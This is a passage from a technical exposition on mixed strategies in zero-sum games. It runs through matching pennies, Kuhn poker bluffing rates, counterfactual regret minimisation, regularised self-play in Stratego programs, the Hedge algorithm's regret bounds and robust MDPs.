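| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1.333 |

Near the equilibrium, playing Top too rarely lowers Row's worst-case payoff twice as much as playing it too often by the same amount, because the line against Left is twice as steep as the line against Right. A fair coin, which was optimal in matching pennies, has an exploitability of 1/3 here.

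Researchers also report the sum of both players' exploitabilities, called NashConv. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling opponents in poker, halves this sum to get a per-player figure. Suppose Row and Column both toss fair coins. Row's best response to Column's coin is to play Top, which earns her 1, and Column's best response to Row's coin is to play Right, which holds her to 0. The game's value is 1/3, so Column's exploitability is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, Row's is 1/3 − 0 = 1/3, and the sum is 1. The value cancels out of the sum, so researchers can calculate NashConv without solving the game first.

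### Indifference

If Column plays Left with probability 1/3, both of Row's actions earn her 1/3, and so does every value of p. Against this opponent, Row gains nothing from her equilibrium mix and would do equally well by always playing Top.

Against this fixed Column, both actions have an advantage of zero, so the gradient is zero everywhere and training leaves p where it started instead of moving it toward 1/3. If Column plays Left slightly more than a third of the time, Top earns more than Bottom and the only optimum is to play Top every time, while if he plays Left slightly less, the only optimum is to play Bottom every time. By the averaging argument, some pure strategy is always a best response to a fixed mix, so the collapse claim holds for this inner problem, subject to the same caveat about ties.

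The claim fails for the game as a whole because Column can respond. If Row plays p = 0.9, she loses nothing while Column keeps to his mix, but once he notices and switches to Right, her average payoff falls to −0.8. Against a Column who responds to p, Top's payoff depends on how often Row plays it, earning her 3 when p is below 1/3 and −1 when p is above. This violates the fixed-reward condition. The separate-choice condition still holds because Row has only one decision to make.

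In equilibrium, Row's mix leaves Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's mix leaves Row indifferent between Top and Bottom. If both players instead keep switching to a pure best response, they cycle. Top leads Column to play Right, Right leads Row to play Bottom, Bottom leads Column to play Left, and Left leads Row back to Top. Training methods for games therefore need some way to settle on a mixture.

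### Playing against a weak opponent

Row's guarantee of 1/3 holds even against the best possible opponent, but she may be facing a much weaker one. Kjeldsen mentions the criticism that the minimax solution is too defensive because it optimises only for the worst case.

Suppose Column makes the mistake of always playing Left. Row could win 3 every time by playing Top, but her equilibrium mix still earns only 1/3, because it earns the same against both of his actions. Her mix would gain from a mistake only if he played an action that his optimal strategy never uses. For example, if the game had a third column that gave her 5 in both rows, her mix would earn 5 whenever he played it.

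Suppose Row thinks that Column plays Left half the time. Her best response is always to play Top, which would earn her 1, three times what she can guarantee. But if she is wrong, or if he catches on, she could lose 1 per game. She can compromise by limiting her exploitability to, say, 0.2. She can then play Top with probability 0.433, which earns 0.433 against the Column she expects and at least 0.133 against any other.

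*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* builds on another compromise, the restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007. It is Row's equilibrium strategy in a modified game where Column has to follow her model of him with some probability w and can play freely otherwise. For the Column who plays Left half the time, Row maximises

w × p + (1 − w) × the lower of 4p − 1 and 1 − 2p.

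When p is above 1/3, the slope of this expression is 3w − 2, so Row should keep to her equilibrium mix if w is below 2/3 and always play Top if it is above 2/3. If w measures how sure she is that he won't respond, she should risk always playing Top only when she is at least two-thirds sure.

### Games that need no mixing

Some zero-sum games have an optimal pure strategy even against an opponent who knows it. Suppose Top against Right paid Row 2 instead of −1. Her expected payoff against Right would then be 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so both lines would rise with p. She should always play Top, which guarantees her 2. Column should always play Right, and neither would gain by switching, even knowing the other's choice. This 2 is a saddle point, an entry that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. When a table has a saddle point, the two pure-strategy calculations give the same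 value and mixing adds nothing.

Chess doesn't need mixing either. It is a game of perfect information, meaning that the players move in turn and see everything that has happened. It is also finite under rules that end it after long repetition or lack of progress. One can in principle solve any such game backwards. In a position one move from the end, the player to move picks the best result, which becomes the value of that position. The same reasoning then applies one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Each step is a choice among fixed values, so a pure choice is always good enough. A player can reveal the resulting strategy without weakening its guarantee, because the guarantee already allows for every reply.

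Nobody has carried out this calculation for all of chess. A player with an imperfect strategy may still have a practical reason to vary her openings, because an opponent who knows which opening she will choose can prepare for its weaknesses.

Randomness matters in matching pennies because the players choose without seeing each other's choice. If Row chose first and showed Column her coin, the game would have perfect information, and she would lose 1 whatever p she used, because he could respond to the side she chose. A mixed strategy therefore protects her only if Column doesn't know the result of her draw when he chooses.

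### Chance or secrecy

If secrecy protects Row, she may not need true randomness. A computer can use a fixed rule to turn a short random seed into a long sequence of moves. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can predict every move, but to anyone else the sequence may look like coin tosses.

The earlier argument that an agent with full memory loses nothing by fixing its seed assumes that the environment doesn't depend on the seed. In a game, an opponent who discovers the seed can change his play to beat it, so fixing the seed is safe only while it stays secret.

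In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) study players who have too few random bits. In equilibrium, each player uses n bits over n rounds, one per round. Suppose Column has only 60 random bits for 100 rounds, and Row knows his method but not his bits. Column then has at most 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. In each round, Row plays the move that most of the remaining sequences predict for that round. After seeing Column's actual move, she crosses out every sequence that disagrees with it.

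If all the remaining sequences agree, Row wins the round for certain. If they split evenly, she wins nothing on average but halves her list. In between, she gets some of each. Budinich and Fortnow show that her expected winnings plus the expected number of bits she learns come to at least 1 per round. Over 100 rounds, the total is at least 100. She can learn at most 60 bits, so she wins at least 40 on average, or 0.4 per round. Column can limit his average loss to this amount by tossing a coin for 60 rounds and playing a fixed pattern for the other 40.

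Row's method would require a list of about 10¹⁸ sequences, and the list doubles with every extra bit. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also consider players whose computing time is at most polynomial in n. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long sequence that no such player can predict noticeably better than by guessing. Using such a generator, the players can come very close to equilibrium in a long enough game with far fewer than n random bits, for example about the square root of n.

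Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) show that without one-way functions, an efficient opponent in any repeated two-player zero-sum game that requires mixing could learn to reconstruct a player's limited randomness from past moves, and then beat her by more than a negligible amount.

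Hubáček and colleagues also show that in some games with partly shared interests, a fixed total amount of randomness is enough to sustain an equilibrium over any number of rounds. This works if each player has an equilibrium of the single game that gives that player a higher payoff than the opponents could hold them to, so everyone has something to lose by deviating. In a zero-sum game, no equilibrium gives a player more than this, so opponents can't deter deviation by threatening to lower the player's payoff.

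In practice, Row can play well with a good pseudorandom generator and a secret seed. If the seed and round number count as part of what she observes, her policy is deterministic, because it gives one action probability 1 in every round. Column sees neither the seed nor her next move, so her play looks random to him.

### Mixing as private information

John Harsanyi applied a similar idea in 1973 to human players, who seldom toss coins before they act. A player who is indifferent between two actions also has no obvious reason to choose exactly the probabilities that keep the opponent indifferent. Harsanyi answered that a payoff table leaves out small private considerations, such as a slight preference for one action on a particular day.

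Suppose Row gets a small bonus for playing Top, and Column gets one for playing Left. The bonuses are drawn independently and uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, and each player knows only their own. Row should play Top if her bonus exceeds a certain threshold and Bottom otherwise, and Column should follow a similar rule for Left. The thresholds that are best responses to each other are both about 0.03. Row then plays Top with probability 0.339, and Column plays Left with probability 0.328. If the bonuses range only from −0.01 to 0.01, the probabilities are 0.334 and 0.333, and they approach 1/3 as the bonuses shrink to zero.

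Neither player tosses a coin in this version, and ties between actions almost never occur. Row's bonus makes her strictly prefer one action, so she has a reason to follow her rule even if Column's behaviour never changes. Column doesn't know her bonus, so he sees her behaviour as the mix of one third. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, players with small independent bonuses like this can come arbitrarily close to any equilibrium, mixed or pure.

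*Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) gives a related result that doesn't require the payoff bonuses. Under fairly weak conditions on what the players know, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that depends on private information, and everyone's expected payoff stays nearly the same whatever the others do. For example, Row could base her choice on the last digits of a number that only she has seen. If Column finds out the number and how she uses it, he can predict her choice and hold her to −1 again.

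## Poker, Stratego and how training finds a mixed strategy

In matching pennies, the players hide only their choices. Poker players also hide their cards, and every bet gives the opponent a clue about them. If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents learn to fold whenever she bets. She can counter this by bluffing, which means betting with weak cards in the hope that the opponent folds. But if she bluffs too often, opponents start to call.

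*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) reduces poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player pays an ante of 1 into the pot and draws a card. The first player then passes or bets 1 more. If she bets, the second player calls by matching the bet, or folds. If she passes, he can pass too or bet, and if he bets, she calls or folds. A player who folds loses the ante. Otherwise the higher card wins 1 if nobody bet and 2 after a call.

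### How often to bluff

Several decisions in this game are easy. Nobody should call a bet with the 1 or fold the 3. The second player should always bet with the 3 after a pass. Neither player gains by opening the betting with the 2, because only the 3 would call.

Suppose the first player holds the 2 and passes, and the second player bets. He always bets with the 3, and he bluffs with the 1 with some probability b. Her two options are worth

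- calling: (2b − 2)/(1 + b),
- folding: −1.

These are equal when 2b − 2 = −1 − b, which gives b = 1/3. When she holds the 2, one in four of the bets she faces is then a bluff, so calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, an average of −1.

If he bluffs more often than this, she should always call with the 2, and he loses 2 on every bluff instead of the 1 he would lose by passing. If he bluffs less often, she should always fold the 2, and then he should bluff every time. If he otherwise plays optimally, a first player who knows his strategy wins an average of 1/18 per hand when he never bluffs and 1/6 when he always bluffs. When he bluffs a third of the time, she loses at least 1/18 on average. She can win at least 1/6 against any deterministic strategy he plays.

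*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives a more general rule. A player considers betting 1 into a pot of K, and as far as the opponent can tell, the player has the better hand with probability P. The player should bluff with probability P/((1 + K)(1 − P)), and the opponent should call with probability K/(1 + K). In Kuhn's game, K is 2 and P is 1/2, so these probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The calling probability is an average over the two cards the first player might hold, since she always calls with the 3 and sometimes with the 2.

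The second player must randomise here because the deck has only one weak card. In a full deck, he could bluff with some weak hands and pass with others, so the deal would supply part of the randomness.

### The complete solution

Kuhn found that the second player has one optimal strategy and the first player has infinitely many. Let g be the probability that the first player bets with the 3 at her first turn. She can choose any g from 0 to 1, and it fixes the rest of her strategy:

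| Player and situation | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| First player bets with the 3 | g |
| First player bluffs with the 1 | g/3 |
| First player calls with the 2, after passing | (1 + g)/3 |
| Second player bluffs with the 1, after a pass | 1/3 |
| Second player calls a bet with the 2 | 1/3 |

The ratio between g and g/3 comes from the same calculation as before. A second player who holds the 2 and faces a bet is indifferent between calling and folding if one bet in four is a bluff.

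The game's value is the same for every g, and it is easiest to calculate at g = 0, where the first player always passes on her first turn.

| Her card | His card | What happens | Her average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | Both pass | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | He bets and she folds | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | He bluffs a third of the time, and she calls a third of the bluffs | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | He bets, and she calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
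| 3 | 1 | He bluffs a third of the time, and she calls | 4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | Both pass | 1 |

The payoffs from the six equally likely deals add up to −1/3, so the game's value to the first player is −1/18. Kuhn suggests that she is at a disadvantage because she has to act first.

The separate-choice condition holds in this game, because each player knows her own card and remembers her own moves. The fixed-reward condition fails, because the payoff of a bluff depends on how often the opponent calls, and the opponent calls more often against a player who bluffs more.

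Changing the size of the bet can remove the need to mix. Suppose the ante is still 1 but the bet is 2. If the second player bluffs with the 1, he wins 1 when she folds the 2 and loses 3 when she holds the 3, an average of −1. Passing also loses 1, so he gains nothing by bluffing even if she always folds the 2. Since he doesn't bluff, she is right to fold the 2. Kuhn notes that the game then has a saddle point, where the second player bets only with the 3 and the value is 0.

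### Why learning goes round in circles

Kuhn solved his game by hand, but larger games need a computer. A common method is self-play, in which a program plays against itself and shifts probability towards the decisions that win. In Kuhn's original game, as in the game with unequal stakes, two players who keep switching to a best response never settle on a strategy.

Small steps don't solve the problem, as matching pennies shows. Let Row play heads with probability 1/2 + x and Column with probability 1/2 + y. Row's expected payoff is 4xy, so her slope is 4y and Column's is −4x. If both take a gradient step of size h at the same time, the new values are

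x + 4hy and y − 4hx.

The step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + 16h², so the distance grows for any h above zero. With h = 0.05, the players go round the equilibrium once in about 32 steps, and each loop nearly doubles their distance from it. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral without reversing it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

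### Averaging past play

The players' current strategies circle the equilibrium as they move away from it. This suggests using the average of all past strategies instead of the latest one.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to their average. Suppose two players use it in matching pennies, both starting with heads and repeating their last action when the counts are tied. The column player then plays heads once, tails 6 times, heads 14 times and tails 22 times. His runs keep getting longer, so his current behaviour never resembles a coin toss. After these 43 rounds he has played heads 35% of the time, about 15 percentage points from the equilibrium of 50%. After about 10,000 rounds, the gap at the end of a run is 1 point. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every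 finite two-player zero-sum game.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) extends averaging to games with many decisions. An action's regret is how much more the player would have earned so far by always taking it in that situation. In each round, the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets.

In this example of Kuhn's game, the first player opens with a pass whatever card she holds. In the first round of training, the second player bluffs half the time when he holds the 1, and she calls half the time when she holds the 2.

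1. Bluffing was worth −1.25 and passing −1, so his policy earned −1.125. The regret is −0.125 for bluffing and 0.125 for passing.
2. Only passing has a positive regret, so he always passes in the second round. Suppose she now always folds the 2. Bluffing would have been worth −0.5, which is 0.5 more than he got, so its total regret rises to 0.375. The regret for passing stays at 0.125.
3. In the third round he bluffs with probability 0.375/(0.375 + 0.125) = 0.75.

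His bluffing rate has gone from 0.5 to 0 to 0.75, and it can keep swinging while its average approaches an equilibrium. CFR is called "counterfactual" because it weights each situation by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead there if the player were trying to reach it. This lets it treat the regrets at each decision separately.

If both players have low regret, their average strategies are hard to exploit. Suppose Row has earned u per round, and no fixed strategy would have earned her more than u + ε. Then no strategy earns more than u + ε against Column's average play. If Column's regret is also at most ε, he cannot hold Row's average play below u − ε. These bounds differ by 2ε, so the players' exploitabilities add up to at most 2ε.

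### Making the current policy converge

An average policy is hard to maintain when the policy is a large neural network, because averaging two networks' weights does not generally average their action probabilities. Another approach changes the objective so that the current policy itself converges.

In the matching pennies example, suppose we subtract a penalty of 0.4x² from Row's payoff and 0.4y² from Column's. With h = 0.05, each step now reduces the distance from the equilibrium by about 2%. The penalty has to be large enough for the step size. If h doubles to 0.1 with the same penalty, the spiral turns outwards again.

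The penalty doesn't move the equilibrium of matching pennies, because that equilibrium is a fair coin, where the penalty is zero. In most games the penalty does shift the equilibrium. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies in which Row wins 1 if both coins show heads, 2 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 2/3. Adding a KL penalty with weight η for each player's departure from a fair coin gives the following regularised equilibria.

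| Weight η | Row's probability of heads | Column's probability of heads | Row's exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.638 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.641 | 0.686 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.669 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

Kubicek and colleagues describe two ways to remove this error. The trainer can gradually reduce η, or move the reference policy (often called the magnet) towards the policy that training has found.

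Regularised Nash dynamics takes the second route:

1. Fix a reference policy and add the penalty to the rewards. Each player loses reward for departing from the reference and gains when the opponent departs, so the game remains zero-sum.
2. Train until the policies settle at the equilibrium of this modified game.
3. Make that equilibrium the new reference and start again.

In the example, with η fixed at 1, Row's probability of heads after each of the first five rounds is 0.478, 0.525, 0.599, 0.668 and 0.715. It overshoots 2/3 and then spirals inwards, with the distance falling by about 17% per round near the end. The limit is exactly 2/3 even though the penalty never gets weaker, because the penalty is zero when a policy equals its reference.

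Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study a related method called magnetic mirror descent. Each update maximises expected reward minus two KL penalties, one for leaving the current policy and one for leaving the magnet. With two actions, a fair coin as the magnet and step size h, the logarithm of the odds between the actions changes to

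(old log-odds + h × difference in expected reward)/(1 + hη).

Dividing by 1 + hη pulls the odds towards even at every step, which damps the circling. The policy stops changing only at the regularised equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues report that the error shrinks by at least a constant proportion per step, and that the method was competitive with CFR in small games.

According to *EMAgnet* (2026), a uniform magnet works poorly in games where most actions are bad, because it either puts probability on strategies that are never worth playing or becomes too weak to support the mixing the game needs. The paper instead uses a running average of the network's own past weights as the magnet. This matched uniform magnets on standard test games and did better in games with strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

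### Randomness from the game and from the penalty

Reducing the penalty's weight towards zero shows where the randomness comes from. In matching pennies with a bonus for tails, Row's probability of heads approaches 2/3, so the game itself requires her to mix. In the first section's choice among rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the probability of the best action approached 1 as the KL penalty weakened, so all the randomness came from the penalty.

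*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes a game between two language models in which a KL penalty supplies all the randomness that equilibrium requires. A generator rewrites a correct reasoning step, and a reward model judges whether the result is correct. The generator gets 1 for a wrong step that passes as correct, 0 for a wrong step the reward model catches, and −1 if its step is still correct. The reward model gets 1 for a correct judgement and −1 for a mistake. Each player's objective also includes the KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

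Without these two terms, the game has a deterministic equilibrium in which the reward model labels every step correctly and the generator always writes the same wrong step. Neither can improve, because the reward model already gets the highest possible reward and the generator can do no better than 0 against it. With the two terms, as with the KL penalty in the first section, every answer the starting models could produce keeps some probability. This spread may help training, because the reward model sees more kinds of error. The trained reward models raised the accuracy of the systems they supervised by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest comparable method, but the experiments don't show how much of this gain came from the added randomness.

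The paper also argues that the penalties make the equilibrium unique and guarantee fast convergence, because each player's objective then has a single peak for any fixed opponent. A single peak does not guarantee this in a game that isn't zero-sum. For example, if the two drivers who must keep to the same side of a narrow road each get an entropy bonus with a weight below 1/2, each objective has a single peak, but there are three equilibria: both drivers keep mostly left, both keep mostly right, or both choose a side by tossing a fair coin. According to a footnote, the paper does not claim that training finds an equilibrium.

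### Poker and the first Stratego program

Averaging worked well in poker. In 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced that they had used a variant of CFR to essentially solve heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The best possible opponent would win an average of only 0.000986 big blinds per hand from their program, Cepheus (the big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit). At that rate, winning one big blind takes about 1,000 hands, and a player can win or lose far more than that by luck in a single hand.

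Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. A Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. The best methods for poker account for every hand a player might hold, but Stratego has too many possible arrangements for this to work.

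DeepMind (2022) presented DeepNash as a Stratego program of human expert level. It used regularised Nash dynamics, with no search during play, and reached the top three on Gravon, an online games site. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), who built a later program, give reasons to doubt that this put DeepNash among the best human players. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on Gravon, but most strong players had already left the site. Its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and attack it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

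### Ataraxos

The later program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks, received money for wins and draws, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Its training cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

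Ataraxos learned by self-play with one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. The first was trained with an entropy bonus, and the second with a KL penalty for departing from a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. Sokota and colleagues started with strong regularisation and large updates, and reduced both during training. This agrees with the matching pennies calculation, where the penalty had to be large enough for the step size. When they weakened the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its entropy collapsed, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit. When they weakened it too slowly, the program stayed weak.

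During play, a third network in Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move from many of these guesses. It then makes one more regularised update to its policy and draws a move from the result, rather than simply choosing the move with the highest estimated value. Sokota and colleagues measured several versions against a fixed opponent using Elo, a rating system in which a higher number means a stronger player.

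| Version | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the trained policy | 1733 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the magnet | 2174 |

Without the penalty for leaving the trained policy, the search comes close to a best response against the program's own model of its opponent. Sokota and colleagues conclude that it exploits quirks of that model that other players don't share. Errors in the value estimates may also contribute, so the large drop may not come only from losing randomness. The difference between the second and fourth rows is small enough to be noise.

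Kubicek and colleagues use the game with the bonus for tails to show another danger of planning during play. If Row's planner assumes that Column keeps to his equilibrium mix, all her actions have the same expected payoff, so it might choose heads every time, which Column could exploit. One protection is for the planner to imagine a game in which Column, after choosing his side, can stop and take what he could have got against Row's original policy. Her new policy is then never more exploitable than the old one. But this method can be too cautious. If her original policy is a fair coin, she has to keep it, although 2/3 would be better. Kubicek and colleagues replaced Column's payoff for stopping with a less cautious estimate, which weakens the guarantee. In Battleship, their program with planning won more than 80% of games against an opponent without it.

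### How much strong programs mix

Ataraxos draws both its starting arrangement and its moves at random. It surrounds its flag with bombs about two-thirds of the time, and a random left-right flip makes each arrangement as likely as its mirror image. Players said its arrangements had less predictable structure than human ones and its movements made its pieces hard to identify. They also noticed that it uses some bluffs less often than people do, and uses others that people consider too risky. A good mixed strategy is selective in this way, with some actions played often, others rarely and many never.

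The entropy of the moves and the arrangements fell smoothly during training. Some of the remaining randomness may come from the penalty rather than the game. In limit hold'em, researchers can calculate exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent would win. Stratego is too large for this, so they have to rely on match results, which are most informative when a strong opponent has many games to find a weakness.

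Sokota and colleagues ran such tests in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per player and more bluffing. Their network without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. He then played another 50 games against the version with search, which arranged its pieces by the same random policy. Although he had already faced that policy, he lost by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws. He did not find a decisive weakness in the 100 games, but a program that searches for a best response might.

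### Whether low exploitability matters

Guarding against the best response may seem pointless if the opponent never finds it. In the previous section, Row's equilibrium mix earned only 1/3 from an opponent she could have beaten for 3. The size of a win matters in poker, so a program that avoids risk can win much less money from weak players than it could have.

In Stratego, a player gives up less by not adapting to its opponent, because only winning counts and ordinary players make many mistakes that hurt them against any sensible strategy. Ataraxos won at least 97 of 100 games against each of five older programs without adapting to any of them.

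Beating people may also not require special methods for reaching equilibrium. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It learned through plain policy-gradient self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing, in seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. These results show that it is very strong against people, but they do not measure its exploitability.

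DeepNash won 84% of its counted games against the players still on Gravon, but 68% at the world championship, where it lost to most of the top players it faced. A designer who expects only casual opponents may reasonably accept some exploitability in return for larger wins. But if strong players can study the program over many games, its results against casual opponents do not reliably predict how it will do against them.

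## Rewards set by an adversary

A program cannot reliably predict what its opponents will do if they can study it. Researchers in online learning, the study of repeated decisions under unknown conditions, therefore look for guarantees that hold whatever happens. In the simplest case, a learner chooses between two actions in each of T rounds. An adversary sets each action's loss for that round, from 0 to 1, and the learner sees both losses after choosing.

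The learner can't guarantee a small total loss, because the adversary could make both actions lose 1 in every round. A fairer measure is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single action that would have done best over all T rounds.

When a deterministic learner chooses between two actions for T rounds, an adversary can make its regret at least T/2. In each round, the adversary works out which action the learner will choose and gives that action a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0, so the learner's total loss is T. The two actions' total losses also add up to T, so always choosing the better one would have given a loss of at most T/2. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that the adversary can set all the losses in advance by simulating the learner's program.

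A learner that tosses a fair coin in every round loses only T/2 on average against these losses. But if one action always loses and the other never does, the learner still loses T/2 on average, while always choosing the better action would lose nothing. The learner has to favour the action with the better record without becoming predictable.

### Exponential weights

The exponential-weights algorithm, also called Hedge, does both. Each action starts with a weight of 1. After every round, the learner multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is the positive learning rate. It then draws its next action with probabilities proportional to the weights. If η is 0.0235 and one action's total loss is 100 higher than the other's, the odds in favour of the better action are e^2.35, or about 10 to 1.

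The bound on regret comes from tracking the sum of the weights. Let N be the number of actions, L the learner's total expected loss and L* the total loss of the best single action.

1. In each round, the sum shrinks by a factor equal to the average of exp(−η × loss) under the learner's probabilities. By a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most exp(−η × expected loss + η²/8).
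2. The sum starts at N, so after T rounds it is at most N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8).
3. The sum is also at least the weight of the best action alone, which is exp(−ηL*).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √(T ln N/2). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this bound to Freund and Schapire. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0235 and the regret is at most about 59. In the same setting, the adversary can force a regret of at least 5,000 on any deterministic learner. A simpler proof in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound of √(2T ln N), twice as large.

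No algorithm can guarantee a regret much below 59. Suppose the adversary tosses a coin in each round to decide which action loses 1. Every learner then loses 5,000 on average, while the luckier action loses about 4,960, so the average regret is about 40. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than √(T ln N).

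Hedge randomises much less when one action is clearly better. If one action loses 1 in every round and the other loses nothing, the odds of Hedge choosing the better action after 500 rounds are about 130,000 to 1. If there is no adversary and the losses follow fixed probabilities, the learner can pick the action that has lost least so far. In easy cases, this rule's regret can stop growing, but an adversary can predict and exploit the rule.

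A learner that can divide its choice among several options doesn't need to randomize. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) defines regret using the average loss, weighted by the learner's probabilities. An investor who splits her money between two funds in those proportions loses exactly this average, so the same bound applies to her without a random draw.

The bound holds even if the adversary knows the algorithm, its current probabilities and every earlier draw, as long as he sets each round's losses before the learner draws its action. If he sees the draw first, he can give the chosen action a loss of 1 every time, and Hedge loses all 10,000 rounds.

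### Who sees the draw

A single choice shows how much the order of moves matters. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1.0 and another gives 0.8. An adversary can reduce these rewards by a total of 0.6, split between the two actions in any way.

If he knows the policy but not the draw, he does the most damage by spending everything on the likelier action. Let p be the probability of the action that pays 1.0. The agent expects

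- 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.4p if p is at least 1/2,
- p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p if p is at most 1/2.

The best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees 0.6. Always taking the better action guarantees only 0.4.

If the adversary sees which action was drawn before he cuts the rewards, he takes 0.6 from that action. The agent then gets 0.4 from the first action and 0.2 from the second. No mixture of the two can average more than 0.4, and a fair coin averages only 0.3, so the agent should always take the first action.

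If the adversary instead has to make his cuts first, and the agent sees them before choosing, his best cuts are 0.4 and 0.2. These leave both actions with a reward of 0.6, so the agent can take either. By the minimax theorem, this equals the expected reward the agent can guarantee by tossing a coin whose result the adversary can't see.

| When the adversary cuts | Best guarantee | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
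| Before the agent chooses, and the agent sees the cuts | 0.6 | Either action |
| After learning the policy, before the draw | 0.6 | Fair coin |
| After seeing the draw | 0.4 | Always the first action |

The payoffs and the budget are the same in all three rows. The agent needs randomness only if the adversary acts after learning the policy and before seeing which action is drawn. The fixed-reward condition fails in that row because an action's reward depends on how likely the agent is to take it.

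Randomising can help even if the adversary sometimes sees the draw. Suppose the adversary sees it with probability s and otherwise knows only the policy. The fair coin then guarantees 0.6 − 0.3s, while always taking the first action still guarantees 0.4. The coin is better when s is below 2/3.

Not every adversary makes randomness worthwhile. If the adversary's budget were 0.2 or less, he could not push the first action's payoff below 0.8, and the agent should always take that action.

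### Models that are partly unknown

An adversary can also represent uncertainty about the model. An engineer who estimates an MDP from data doesn't know its rewards and transition probabilities exactly, but may be confident that they lie within some set. In a robust MDP, a policy's value is its expected return under the worst model in that set.

Whether the best policy has to randomise depends on how the set links the adversary's choices for different actions. A set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the model for each state separately, though the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. It is sa-rectangular if the adversary can choose separately for every state-action pair. According to *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem found in 2013 that randomising can raise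 the worst-case return for s-rectangular sets but not for sa-rectangular ones.

The example with payoffs of 1.0 and 0.8 is s-rectangular because the two cuts share one budget. It becomes sa-rectangular if the adversary can cut each payoff by up to 0.6 independently. He then cuts both in full, leaving 0.4 and 0.2, so the agent should always take the first action. These are the same payoffs as when he sees the draw. An adversary with separate budgets gains nothing from seeing the draw, because he never has to choose which action to attack.

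Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the general result. With an sa-rectangular set, the worst-case value of each action doesn't depend on the policy. The worst-case value of a mixture is the average of these values, so some single action is at least as good. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary must choose one model against the whole mixture. The worst-case value is the lowest of the mixture's average values under the possible models, and this can be highest at a mixture, as at p = 1/2 above. Grand-Clément relates sa-rectangular models to games of perfect information, such as chess, and s-rectangular models to games where the players move simultaneously.

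The best mixture can be uneven. In one of the examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The best mixture can also leave out some actions. If the adversary's choices in a state can vary in d independent directions, mixing d + 1 actions there is enough.

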